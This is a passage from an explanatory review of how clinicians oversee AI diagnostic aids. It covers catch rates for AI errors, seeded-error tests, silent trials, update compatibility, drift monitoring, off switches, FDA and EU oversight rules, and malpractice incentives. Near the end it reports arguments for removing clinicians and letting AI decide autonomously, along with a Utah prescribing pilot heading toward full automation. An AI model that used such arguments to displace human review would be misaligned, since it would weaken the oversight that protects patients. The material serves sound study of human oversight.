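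Relative self-reliance can be much higher than the catch rate. In the dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues, physicians kept 31 of the 48 correct first answers that the language model contradicted, so their relative self-reliance was 65%. Their catch rate was only 34%, because it also counts 44 cases in which their first answer was wrong. Relative self-reliance measures how well physicians resisted bad advice, but the catch rate is closer to what a patient needs to know, since an error does the same harm whether the aid misled the doctor or the doctor had already made the same error.

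*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) gives a further reason to record a first answer, which is that researchers can then calculate how well someone could have done by combining the two opinions in the best possible way, and compare the team with that. But answering first may change how people treat the advice. A clinician who has already committed to an answer may be harder to mislead than one who sees the aid's output on opening the case, as happens with many aids. Everett and colleagues found that physicians who consulted the model first scored three points higher overall, but the difference was not statistically significant and the model was usually right, so the trial provides little evidence about which order helps physicians catch errors.

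Written cases and stored images let researchers plant errors and know the right answer. In live care, the errors and time pressure are real, but the right answer may not be known for months, if ever. Few studies follow patients long enough to learn it. Only four of the 26 studies of treatment decisions in the review by Strong and colleagues used patients' clinical outcomes as a measure of success.

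Asking clinicians how much they trust the aid is much easier than measuring a catch rate, but their ratings are a poor substitute. Of the 57 studies in the same review that measured trust, 41 used participants' own ratings. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study with mostly nurses, participants rated wrong recommendations as less trustworthy on average but still accepted half of them.

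### The AI label and the information

Critics of the first trial by Qazi and his colleagues objected that wrong advice from a colleague might have misled physicians just as much. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues had already run a relevant experiment, reported in *Do as AI say* (2021). They gave 138 radiologists and 127 specialists in internal or emergency medicine eight chest X-rays, each with a short history and a suggested diagnosis. Human experts had written all the suggestions, but half of the participants read that the advice came from an AI system, and the other half that it came from an experienced radiologist. Each participant received accurate advice in six cases and wrong advice in two.

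The label made no significant difference to how often physicians diagnosed the patient correctly, but physicians in both groups did far worse with wrong advice than with accurate advice. Radiologists rated the advice as worse when they thought it came from an AI system, yet this did not measurably affect their diagnoses, which is another reason to distrust ratings. The experiment had no unaided group, so it can't show how many of the mistakes the wrong advice caused. Gaube and colleagues deliberately left that group out because they considered judging someone else's suggestion a different task from making a diagnosis from scratch.

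A Danish experiment compared AI with a familiar test rather than with a colleague. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI Adoption by Human Experts*, asked 372 primary care physicians to estimate the probability that patients in written cases had a bacterial urinary tract infection. The physicians gave one estimate from the symptoms and another after seeing a positive or negative result. For some, the result came from a dipstick, a strip that changes colour in urine. For others, it came from a hypothetical AI tool that predicted the laboratory result from the patient's records. The researchers stated the same sensitivity (80%) and specificity (60%) for both.

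The two results were equally accurate, so they should have moved the physicians' estimates equally. The dipstick moved them by 18.5 percentage points on average, and the AI tool moved them 7.6 points (41%) less. Of the physicians who saw the AI result, 34% hardly changed their estimates in most of their cases, compared with 7% of those who saw the dipstick result.

The physicians also failed to see that a negative AI result is more informative than a positive one at this sensitivity and specificity, though they understood this about the dipstick. A positive result doubles the odds of infection and a negative result divides them by three, so a physician who starts at a 50% probability of infection should go up to 67% or down to 25%. Huang and colleagues' estimates imply that physicians with the AI tool went up to about 65% but down only to about 35%. This affected treatment. Among physicians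 who would have prescribed an antibiotic, those who then saw a negative result were 15 percentage points less likely to change their minds if it came from the AI tool rather than the dipstick. Medical schools teach that this type of dipstick is good for ruling out an infection, and the researchers think physicians had no such rule for the AI tool.

The invented patients had no true diagnosis, so the experiment can't measure how often physicians catch the AI tool's errors. It does show that physicians gave the tool less weight than its stated accuracy justified. The dipstick was also familiar and the AI tool was new, so the two differed in more than their labels.

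Neither experiment suggests that physicians defer to advice because it is labeled as coming from AI. In the first, wrong information misled them whatever its supposed source, and in the second, a new tool made them more cautious. These results support the critics of Qazi's trial, at least for software that a doctor has just started using. Neither experiment tested doctors who had used a program for a year and found it nearly always right.

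### Average results across many experiments

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments from medicine and other fields. To combine results from different tests, they expressed each one as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74) but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (*g* = −0.23, −0.39 to −0.07).

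The invented clinicians fit this pattern. Their accuracy is 82.5% alone and 89% with the aid, while the aid's accuracy is 90% by itself. The team is less accurate than the aid because the clinicians reject 45 of its correct outputs and catch only 35 of its errors.

When people were better than the AI, people and AI together tended to beat either alone (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination tended to do worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). In an earlier study that Vaccaro and colleagues give as an example, an AI was 73% accurate on two tasks. People who were 81% accurate at classifying birds reached 90% with its help, but people who were 55% accurate at spotting fake hotel reviews reached only 69%, less than the AI alone. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves. Clinicians may therefore find it harder to add anything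 as aids improve, although the studies date from 2020 to 2023 and many participants were students or online workers.

Showing the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average. Results varied greatly between experiments, so the pooled figures poorly predict the results for any particular aid.

Newer reviews of medical studies agree that aids usually help clinicians, but that teams often fail to beat whichever of the clinician or the AI does better alone. Liu and colleagues analysed 52 clinical studies and found that teams outperformed both the clinician and the AI less often than expected, according to *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that clinicians with a language model did not always do better than the model alone, and that documentation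 improved in quality while factual error rates stayed at roughly 26% to 36%. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomized study, assisted physicians and the AI alone did not differ significantly, but the confidence interval was too wide to rule out a large difference in either direction.

For cancer imaging, *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* pooled 23 studies. Sensitivity was 66% without AI and 79% with it, and specificity was 82% without AI and 87% with it, though the review reports that the overall difference in accuracy was not statistically significant. Like MASAI's totals, these figures can't be used to calculate a catch rate.

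### Why an accurate aid may not help radiologists

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), 227 radiologists estimated the probability of diseases from chest X-rays. The researchers varied whether the radiologists saw an AI model's predictions and the patient's clinical history. The reference standard was the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists. Seeing the clinical history improved the participants' average performance, but seeing the model's predictions did not, even though the model was more accurate than 78% of them.

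The model's confident predictions helped radiologists and its uncertain ones did harm, a difference the average effect does not show. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that, overall, radiologists gave the model's predictions too little weight compared with their own judgment.

Giving the model's advice too little weight can't explain the harm, because someone who only undervalues useful advice still gains something from it. The researchers attribute the harm to a second mistake, treating the model's opinion as independent of one's own. Suppose a radiologist and a model both start from even odds, and each estimates a 70% probability of disease after detecting the same faint shadow. Because both relied on that shadow, the combined probability is still 70%, rather than the 84% that two opinions based on different evidence would justify.

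The Danish physicians made this mistake too. In the second part of that experiment, some of them read that the AI tool had already taken the dipstick result into account, then saw a positive dipstick result next to a positive AI result. They prescribed antibiotics almost twice as often as after the same AI result alone.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to combine the information properly, most cases should go either to the model or to a radiologist working without it. They base this on average accuracy and the cost of radiologists' time. A hospital that followed this advice would have no one checking the cases it gave to the model.

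The experiment used three designs. In the first, radiologists never saw the same patient twice, so they couldn't remember an earlier answer, but the researchers couldn't compare a radiologist's readings of the same X-ray with and without the model. In the second, radiologists read every patient under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings. This allows that comparison but relies on radiologists forgetting their earlier answers. In the third, they always answered first without the model and then with it, so practice or fatigue could affect the comparison. The researchers found no sign that the order affected the quality of diagnosis.

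### Finding out who catches errors

If some clinicians reliably benefited less from an aid, a hospital could train them differently or give them a different tool. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) looked for such clinicians among 140 radiologists reading chest X-rays. They measured error as the distance between a radiologist's stated probability and the reference, on a scale from 0 to 100. Without the aid, the radiologists' errors ranged from about 6 to 14 points. The aid's estimated effect ranged from reducing a radiologist's error by 1.4 points to increasing it by 1.3 points.

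Years of experience, a specialty in chest imaging, familiarity with AI tools and unaided skill did not predict which radiologists would benefit. Weaker radiologists seemed to gain significantly more when Yu and colleagues measured skill and benefit on the same cases, but the relationship was no longer significant when they used separate cases for each. The first result probably reflects the tendency of extreme scores to drift towards the average, which may also have affected the best readers in the British mammography trial.

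Yu and colleagues found that the accuracy of the predictions mattered more than the characteristics of the radiologists, and that wrong predictions made the radiologists perform worse. Dratsch and colleagues found that experienced radiologists were better at resisting wrong ratings. These findings are compatible because Yu and colleagues measured the benefit over right and wrong predictions together, and a radiologist who rejects more wrong predictions may also reject more correct ones.

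To identify which individuals miss the aid's errors, a test has to show each person many of those errors. Gaube and colleagues classed 28% of radiologists as susceptible because they gave a wrong diagnosis in both cases with wrong advice, and another 28% as critical because they were right in both. These shares imply that radiologists were right in about half of such cases. If every radiologist had a 50% chance of being right in each case, 25% would get both wrong and 25% would get both right. Nearly all of the apparent difference between susceptible and critical radiologists could therefore be luck.

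### What a hospital can measure

In a silent trial, the aid runs on live patients but staff can't see its output. This provides two of the missing figures. It shows how often the aid is wrong on the hospital's own patients, provided someone establishes the correct answers later. It also gives an unaided baseline for the cases the aid gets right and the cases it gets wrong, because clinicians decide without it. In the invented example, a silent trial would fill in the first row of the table but not the second, because staff can't follow or override an output they haven't seen.

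After the aid goes live, the hospital could estimate the catch rate by combining the silent trial's error rate with the override log. If the aid was wrong in 10% of cases in the trial, there should be about 100 errors in the next 1,000 cases. If a panel confirms that 35 overrides were correct, the estimated catch rate is 35%. This estimate is reliable only while the aid and the patients stay the same. If a software update raised the error rate to 15%, 35 catches out of 150 errors would be a rate of 23%, but the hospital would still estimate 35%.

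A hospital can look for accepted errors directly with a blind second review. It draws a random sample of cases in which clinician and aid agreed and gives them to another clinician, who sees neither the aid's output nor the first decision. A sample of 200 from the 920 agreed cases should contain about 14 errors. If the review confirms 14, the 95% confidence interval is about 39 to 105 errors among all 920, which puts the catch rate between 25% and 47%. That range is wide, but the hospital would still learn that its clinicians were missing more than half of the aid's errors.

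Confirming the errors is difficult because the second reviewer makes mistakes too. If reviewers are as good as the unaided clinicians in the example, they will recognize only about 8 of the 14 errors and wrongly dispute about 28 of the 186 correct decisions. A panel, a later test or the patient's recovery has to settle each disagreement, and errors that the reviewer also missed stay hidden. These errors are likely to be in the hardest cases, so a blind review will usually overstate the catch rate.

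Seeded errors avoid this problem because the hospital knows which outputs are wrong, so it can measure the catch rate directly. If clinicians caught 14 of 40 seeded errors, the catch rate would be 35%, with a confidence interval of about 22% to 50%. The result depends heavily on how realistic the errors are, since a misspelled drug name tests something different from a plausible wrong dose. The best source of realistic errors is probably mistakes the aid has made before.

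An error planted in live work to test a team could hurt a patient if nobody catches it. For scans, a hospital can avoid this risk by adding old cases with known answers to the day's list, since no patient is waiting for those results. For a drafted letter or a proposed dose, someone would have to remove the planted error before the clinician's decision was carried out, and this safeguard must work every time. Some tests would be hard to justify at all. To test whether a nurse recognizes sepsis without an alert, a hospital would have to suppress a correct alert about a real patient, and the delay could do harm before anyone stepped in.

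To be fair to staff, a hospital can tell them in advance that some of the aid's outputs will be deliberately false, without saying which, and promise not to use the results for discipline. The announcement may make staff more careful for a while, so the first results could overstate how well they usually catch errors. Frequent use of false outputs also gives clinicians a reason to doubt the true ones.

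## Preventing unnoticed failures: workflow, monitoring and law

If a hospital finds that its clinicians catch only a third of an aid's errors, it can change how they work with the aid, for instance by having them decide before they see its output. It also has to monitor the software, because an update can create errors where staff don't expect them. The law can also discourage doctors from disagreeing with the aid if they might be sued for doing so.

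### Deciding before seeing the output

A clinician who records a decision before seeing the aid's output has to examine the whole case, and any suspicion they record stays on record even if the aid marks nothing. Recording first should help most with omission errors. An instruction to look first, like the one ImageChecker users had, is weaker because a reader can still drop an unrecorded suspicion when no mark appears.

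*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested how the order of reading affected 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who had to enter a provisional answer before seeing the AI's findings agreed with the findings less often, whether the findings were right or wrong. When they disagreed with the findings, they were less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. Entering a provisional answer did not make the task take longer.

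Committing to an answer therefore made people less likely to be misled by wrong advice, but also less likely to accept a correction. In the dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues, a language model's advice led physicians to correct 110 wrong answers and abandon 23 right ones. If a procedure had cut both kinds of change by a tenth, the physicians would have kept about two more right answers and made 11 fewer corrections. Recording a decision first makes most sense where a missed case does far more harm than a false alarm.

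AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* reports that reading a scan before and after seeing the AI's output may take longer than reading it once, and that the expected gain in accuracy is still theoretical. A screening programme like MASAI's would have to hide the risk score until the first radiologist had entered a decision, but it could probably keep most of its savings, which came from using fewer second readers.

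The method works poorly for drafted text, because a doctor who has already written the discharge summary doesn't need the draft. But before opening the draft, the doctor could list the two or three facts it must contain, such as that a blood thinner was stopped.

### A second reader or a prompt

A second person helps only if they make different mistakes from the first. Two-person flight crews sharing an aid caught no more of its errors than people working alone. A second reader is more independent if they can't see the aid's output.

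In the earlier invented set of 1,000 X-rays, the aid makes 100 errors and clinicians accept 65 of them. A second clinician working without the aid gets 60% of such cases right, and so would dispute about 39 of the 65 if the two clinicians' mistakes were independent. The number would be lower in practice, because cases that are hard for one clinician tend to be hard for another. The hospital would have to pay for 1,000 extra readings, and for someone to settle about 220 disagreements between the two clinicians, to find at most 39 of the errors.

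A prompt to consider alternatives requires fewer resources. Before signing, a clinician might have to name one other diagnosis and a finding that would support it. This could remind them of a possibility they had overlooked because of the aid's output, such as pneumonia in a patient with a high score for heart failure.

The evidence for such interruptions comes partly from outside medicine. In *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), 199 online participants chose healthier ingredients for meals with an AI's help. Some had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, wait for it or ask to see it. These participants followed wrong suggestions less often than people who saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. However, participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best. The experiment did not test prompts to name an alternative.

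Like confidence ratings, source links and withheld predictions, a prompt works only if clinicians respond as its designers intended. If it appears on every case, they may learn to type the same alternative each time.

### When an update moves the errors

Clinicians who use an aid for months may learn where it fails. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, showed that an update can make this knowledge wrong. In their experiments, online workers learned from experience when to trust an AI adviser. An update that made the adviser more accurate could still hurt the team's performance if it introduced errors where the adviser had been reliable. The researchers measured this with a compatibility score:

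$$\text{compatibility} = \frac{\text{cases that both versions get right}}{\text{cases that the old version gets right}}$$

Suppose an aid reads 1,000 chest X-rays and makes most of its errors on films from portable machines. Clinicians know this and catch 75% of its errors on those films, but only 25% on others. The table compares the old version with two equally accurate updates.

| | Old version | Incompatible update | Compatible update |
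|---|---|---|---|
| Errors on portable films | 80 | 0 | 48 |
| Errors on other films | 20 | 60 | 12 |
| Accuracy of the aid | 90% | 94% | 94% |
| Errors clinicians catch | 65 | 15 | 39 |
| Errors they accept | 35 | 45 | 21 |
| Compatibility with the old version | | 93% | 100% |

The incompatible update makes 40 fewer errors, but clinicians accept ten more incorrect outputs. They may also keep rejecting correct outputs on portable films, a loss the table does not include.

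Bansal and colleagues found that ordinary retraining did not produce compatible updates on data from three fields, including the prediction of deaths in hospital. Their remedy adds a penalty during training for each case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. A larger penalty makes the update more compatible but can make it less accurate.

Unlike the workers in the experiments, doctors often don't find out quickly whether the aid was right, so they may know little about where it tends to err. If so, an update's compatibility with the old version matters less than its accuracy. A hospital can check an update by running both versions on the same recent cases and looking at the ones that only the new version gets wrong. If those cases have something in common, the hospital can warn staff before introducing the update.

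### Local tests, drift and the off switch

A hospital also has to test an aid on its own patients before using it, because a threshold that suits one hospital may not suit another, as the revised Epic model showed. In a 2023 survey analysed in *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025), 61% of the hospitals that used predictive models had checked the models' accuracy on local data and 44% had checked for bias. A US government data brief, *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023–2024* (2025), put the share checking accuracy at about four in five in 2024.

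These are hospitals' own answers, and they don't show how good the tests were. A hospital that counted sepsis scores up to discharge, including scores from patients already on antibiotics, could truthfully report that it had checked accuracy. The surveys also don't show how many hospitals tested whether their clinicians caught the aid's errors.

An aid that passes testing can get worse without any update, because patients, equipment or treatment change. This is called drift. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) describes a case at the University of Michigan early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Many patients had fevers without bacterial sepsis, so Epic's sepsis model sent false alerts. The hospital's clinical AI committee took the model out of use in April 2020.

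Staff soon notice when an aid raises too many alerts, but they may not notice when it raises too few. A hospital can detect both problems by tracking the aid's alert rate. At the rate Wong and colleagues found in Michigan, about 181 of every 1,000 admissions set off an alert, and with only chance variation the count would usually fall between about 157 and 205. A count of 130 would be a reason to investigate. The cause could be a healthier group of patients or a laboratory feed that had stopped sending results. But the count can stay steady even if the aid flags the wrong patients, so someone still has to check a sample of cases against the correct answers.

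Someone must also have the authority to act on such a warning. A committee that meets monthly can decide whether to retire an aid, but when a fault occurs on a Saturday night, a named person on duty must be able to switch the aid off without asking the vendor. The hospital also needs a plan for working without it. A screening programme that uses software to decide which mammograms get a second reader would suddenly need many more radiologists if the software were switched off.

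### American and European rules

In the United States, some software reaches hospitals without review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which makes local testing more important. In 2016, Congress exempted decision support software from the definition of a medical device if it meets four criteria. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that software that analyses medical images fails the first criterion, so mammography aids and polyp detectors remain devices. The second is that the software displays or analyses medical information, and the third is that it supports a professional's decisions. The fourth is that the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation, and so does not have to rely primarily on it.

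The FDA revised its interpretation of these criteria in January 2026, in *Clinical Decision Support Software*. Lawyers have described the guidance's treatment of automation bias in apparently opposite ways. JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* reports that the FDA removed a discussion of automation bias and urgent decisions. Mondaq's *A relaxing 2026* reports that the FDA moved urgency from the third criterion to the fourth, because it considers automation bias more likely when professionals have too little time to consider other information. An article in the National Law Review agrees and adds that the FDA will also consider how automated the software is. It notes that under one passage, possibly through an oversight, software for urgent decisions still fails the third criterion.

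The two accounts are compatible if the first describes only the third criterion. In most of the text, urgent use no longer rules out an exemption, but it still counts against one. The change matters for aids that advise doctors during emergencies, when there may be no time to check an aid's reasons.

The agency also relaxed its approach to software that gives a single recommendation, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate. The National Law Review article points out that the guidance doesn't explain how the agency will judge whether that is the case. If the developer is wrong to think there is only one appropriate option, the software won't show the doctor the others.

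The fourth criterion depends on whether a professional can check a recommendation. The experiment with medical students and an on-screen drug reference suggests that people often don't check recommendations even when they can. A developer can meet the criterion without showing that clinicians catch any errors.

The European Union regulates human oversight more directly. KG Legal's *Artificial Intelligence In Healthcare* (2026) notes that the AI Act classifies most AI-enabled medical devices as high-risk. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes being able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, override an output and stop the system. Article 26 requires users such as hospitals to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to suspend use of the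 system if they have reason to think it poses a risk to health.

These duties were to apply to AI in medical devices from August 2027, but the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, has postponed them to 2 August 2028. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the package took effect in July 2026.

Article 14 does not set a minimum share of errors that human overseers must catch. Awareness of automation bias is a modest safeguard, because flight crews and physicians still missed an aid's errors after training. A hospital could satisfy the article on paper with a training course and an off switch, but it would need tests like those with seeded errors to find out whether the oversight was effective.

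### Why agreeing with the aid is safer in court

A doctor deciding whether to override an aid may think about a lawsuit as well as the patient. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment with more than 1,300 adults who acted as jurors. In one case, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a patient's brain. About 56% sided with the patient when AI was not mentioned, 50% when an AI system had also missed the bleed, and nearly three-quarters when the AI had found it.

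Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, gives exact figures of 72.9% for the brain bleed and 78.7% for a missed lung cancer in cases where the AI was right and the radiologist was wrong. The Axios article appeared in November 2026, but these results come from the experiment published in NEJM AI in 2025.

Jurors were more lenient toward the radiologist when they were told about the AI's error rates. When both the radiologist and the AI had missed the bleed, half of jurors sided with the patient, but only a third did if they learned how often the AI's negative results were wrong. Michael Bernstein, who led the research, suspects that people assume AI is always right unless told otherwise.

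Whether the radiologist read the scan before seeing the AI's result also affected jurors. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* (2026), 282 people read about another missed brain bleed that an AI system had correctly flagged. The patient then received a clot-dissolving drug and suffered irreversible brain damage. Half of the participants read that the radiologist had looked at the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, and the other half read that the radiologist had looked at it both before and after seeing the result.

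Among those told of a single reading, 106 of 142 (74.7%) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) among those told of two. The difference is 22 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 11 to 33). The 52.9% is close to the 56% from the earlier experiment without AI, so reading first may remove most of the penalty for disagreeing with a correct AI.

The patient suffered the same injury in both versions. The radiologist who read the scan twice missed the bleed unaided and then dismissed a correct warning, so jurors were rewarding the procedure and not a better result. That still gives radiologists a legal reason to read scans unaided first, which may be safer. A record of the first reading could make a radiologist look worse if they found something and then changed their mind because the AI found nothing, a case the scenario did not include.

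Fear of such records may change how radiologists read. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023), six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, once without AI and three times with supposed AI results, 12 of which were deliberately wrong. The wrong results led them to make errors they had not made without AI. The effect was smaller when they believed the AI's results would be deleted rather than kept in the patient's file. The study had only six readers, but it suggests that radiologists sometimes agree with an aid to protect themselves. Deleting the results, however, would destroy the evidence a hospital needs to measure its catch rate.

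Doctors may judge other doctors in a similar way. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) described a patient with ovarian cancer whose chemotherapy dose harmed her. An AI system had recommended either the standard dose or a different one, and her doctor had accepted or rejected the recommendation. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that other reasonably careful practitioners could have made the same decision.

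| Doctor's response to the AI | 1,202 US adults | 248 German physicians | 1,358 German adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the standard dose | 5.5 | 6.0 | 5.2 |
| Rejected the standard dose | 4.7 | 5.3 | 4.7 |
| Accepted a non-standard dose | 5.2 | 6.1 | 4.8 |
| Rejected a non-standard dose | 5.0 | 5.8 | 4.9 |

The German physicians' views matter because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. All three groups rated a doctor who rejected standard advice lower than one who accepted it. They did not rate a doctor who rejected a non-standard dose clearly higher than one who accepted it, even though rejecting it meant following usual practice. The groups sometimes rated doctors significantly lower for disagreeing with the AI, but never for agreeing with it.

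Overriding an aid also takes more work than following it. Toro-Tobon (2026), in *Clinician in the loop*, imagines a specialist who considers a thyroid nodule harmless when software has flagged it as highly suspicious. To overrule the software, the specialist has to document the decision, reassure the patient and justify not doing a biopsy. Ordering the biopsy is easier to defend, even if the patient doesn't need it.

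Real courts have had little chance to confirm any of this. Medical Economics (2025) quotes an executive at a large malpractice insurer who knew of no documented American case in which AI was central to the claim. KevinMD's *Why AI has outpaced medical malpractice law* (2026) reports that the insurer's chief executive had still seen almost no AI-related lawsuits in June 2026. Mock jurors who read a short account also don't hear expert witnesses or deliberate. Even so, fear of being sued can affect what doctors do long before a court rules.

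The American Medical Association is calling for laws to protect physicians when an AI product they used as intended harms a patient, Bettelheim and Owens (2026) report in *Docs' AI angst*. Under the proposal, hospitals that require staff to use a product would be responsible for harm from its errors. NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice* adds that the policy would also protect physicians who decline to follow a recommendation.

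Protecting doctors who override an aid could help catch errors, because it would remove a reason to accept advice they doubt. Protecting doctors who follow the aid could weaken their reason to check its advice, unless using it "as intended" includes checking. This second protection would also give vendors and hospitals more reason to prevent errors themselves.

### The case for removing the clinician

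A hospital might do better to leave clinicians out of a decision if they catch few AI errors and sometimes reject good advice. Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla make this case in the JAMA essay *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (2026). They write that AI already rivals or outperforms physicians at eliciting information, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing according to guidelines and managing chronic disease. They expect the gap to widen as models improve and physicians lose skills. They argue that when AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it is also better than the two together, so adding a human to correct its errors is likely to make care worse.

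Vinod Khosla is a venture capitalist and Neal Khosla runs a health technology company, as EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* notes. Both have a financial interest in the conclusion, but evidence supports the argument. AI alone outperformed people using it in the first trial by Goh and colleagues. It also did so on average in the experiments pooled by Vaccaro and colleagues where AI alone outperformed people working without it.

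In the invented X-ray example, removing the clinicians would raise accuracy by one point, because they catch 35 errors but reject 45 correct outputs. But patients would be better off with the clinicians if the average caught error would have done more than about 1.3 times (45 divided by 35) as much harm as the average wrong rejection.

The comparison also changes if the aid gets worse. With the clinicians' behaviour fixed, the team is more accurate than the aid whenever

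$$0.95(1-e) + 0.35e > 1-e$$

where *e* is the share of cases in which the aid is wrong. This holds when *e* is above 12.5%. If a faulty update raised the error rate from 10% to 20%, the aid alone would be right in 80% of cases and the team in 83%. Even clinicians who slightly lower accuracy in normal times can limit the damage from a failure nobody has noticed. An aid with a 1% error rate would leave far more room for a decline before they became useful.

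Most physicians and patients want clinicians to keep the final say. EMARKETER cites a survey in which 99% of physicians wanted final authority over AI-assisted recommendations. *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds* (Thompson, 2026) reports that 56% of American patients would be comfortable with AI making decisions that their doctor could override, but only 9% wanted it to decide without a doctor's review. These preferences matter for consent and trust, but they don't show which arrangement is safer.

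In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji argues that much of the evidence for AI comes from simulated patients and measures single steps, such as choosing a test, and that doing better on these steps doesn't necessarily improve patients' health. He cites a randomized trial in Kenyan clinics in which a language model improved the documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but didn't change how often treatment failed. The trial tested an aid for clinicians, so it doesn't show how AI would perform alone, but it does show why a trial of autonomous care should measure patient outcomes.

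Utah has begun testing a chatbot called Doctronic that renews existing prescriptions, according to AP's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). Doctors review every order in the first phase, and full automation is planned for later. Eleven members of the state's medical licensing board asked for the programme to stop, citing the risk of side effects and drug interactions. The review phase could provide useful evidence if the company recorded its doctors' decisions before they saw the chatbot's. If the doctors only approved orders the chatbot had already written, a low rate of disagreement could mean either that the chatbot was safe or that the doctors were not checking its orders.

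The AMA has proposed a test that could in principle allow AI systems more autonomy. Kallur's *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework* describes guidance from October 2026 under which an AI system is given clinical authority based on evidence and keeps it through demonstrated performance. The guidance isn't binding, but a hospital that followed it would decide how much oversight an aid needs for each task, and would review that decision when the aid or the patients it is used for changed.
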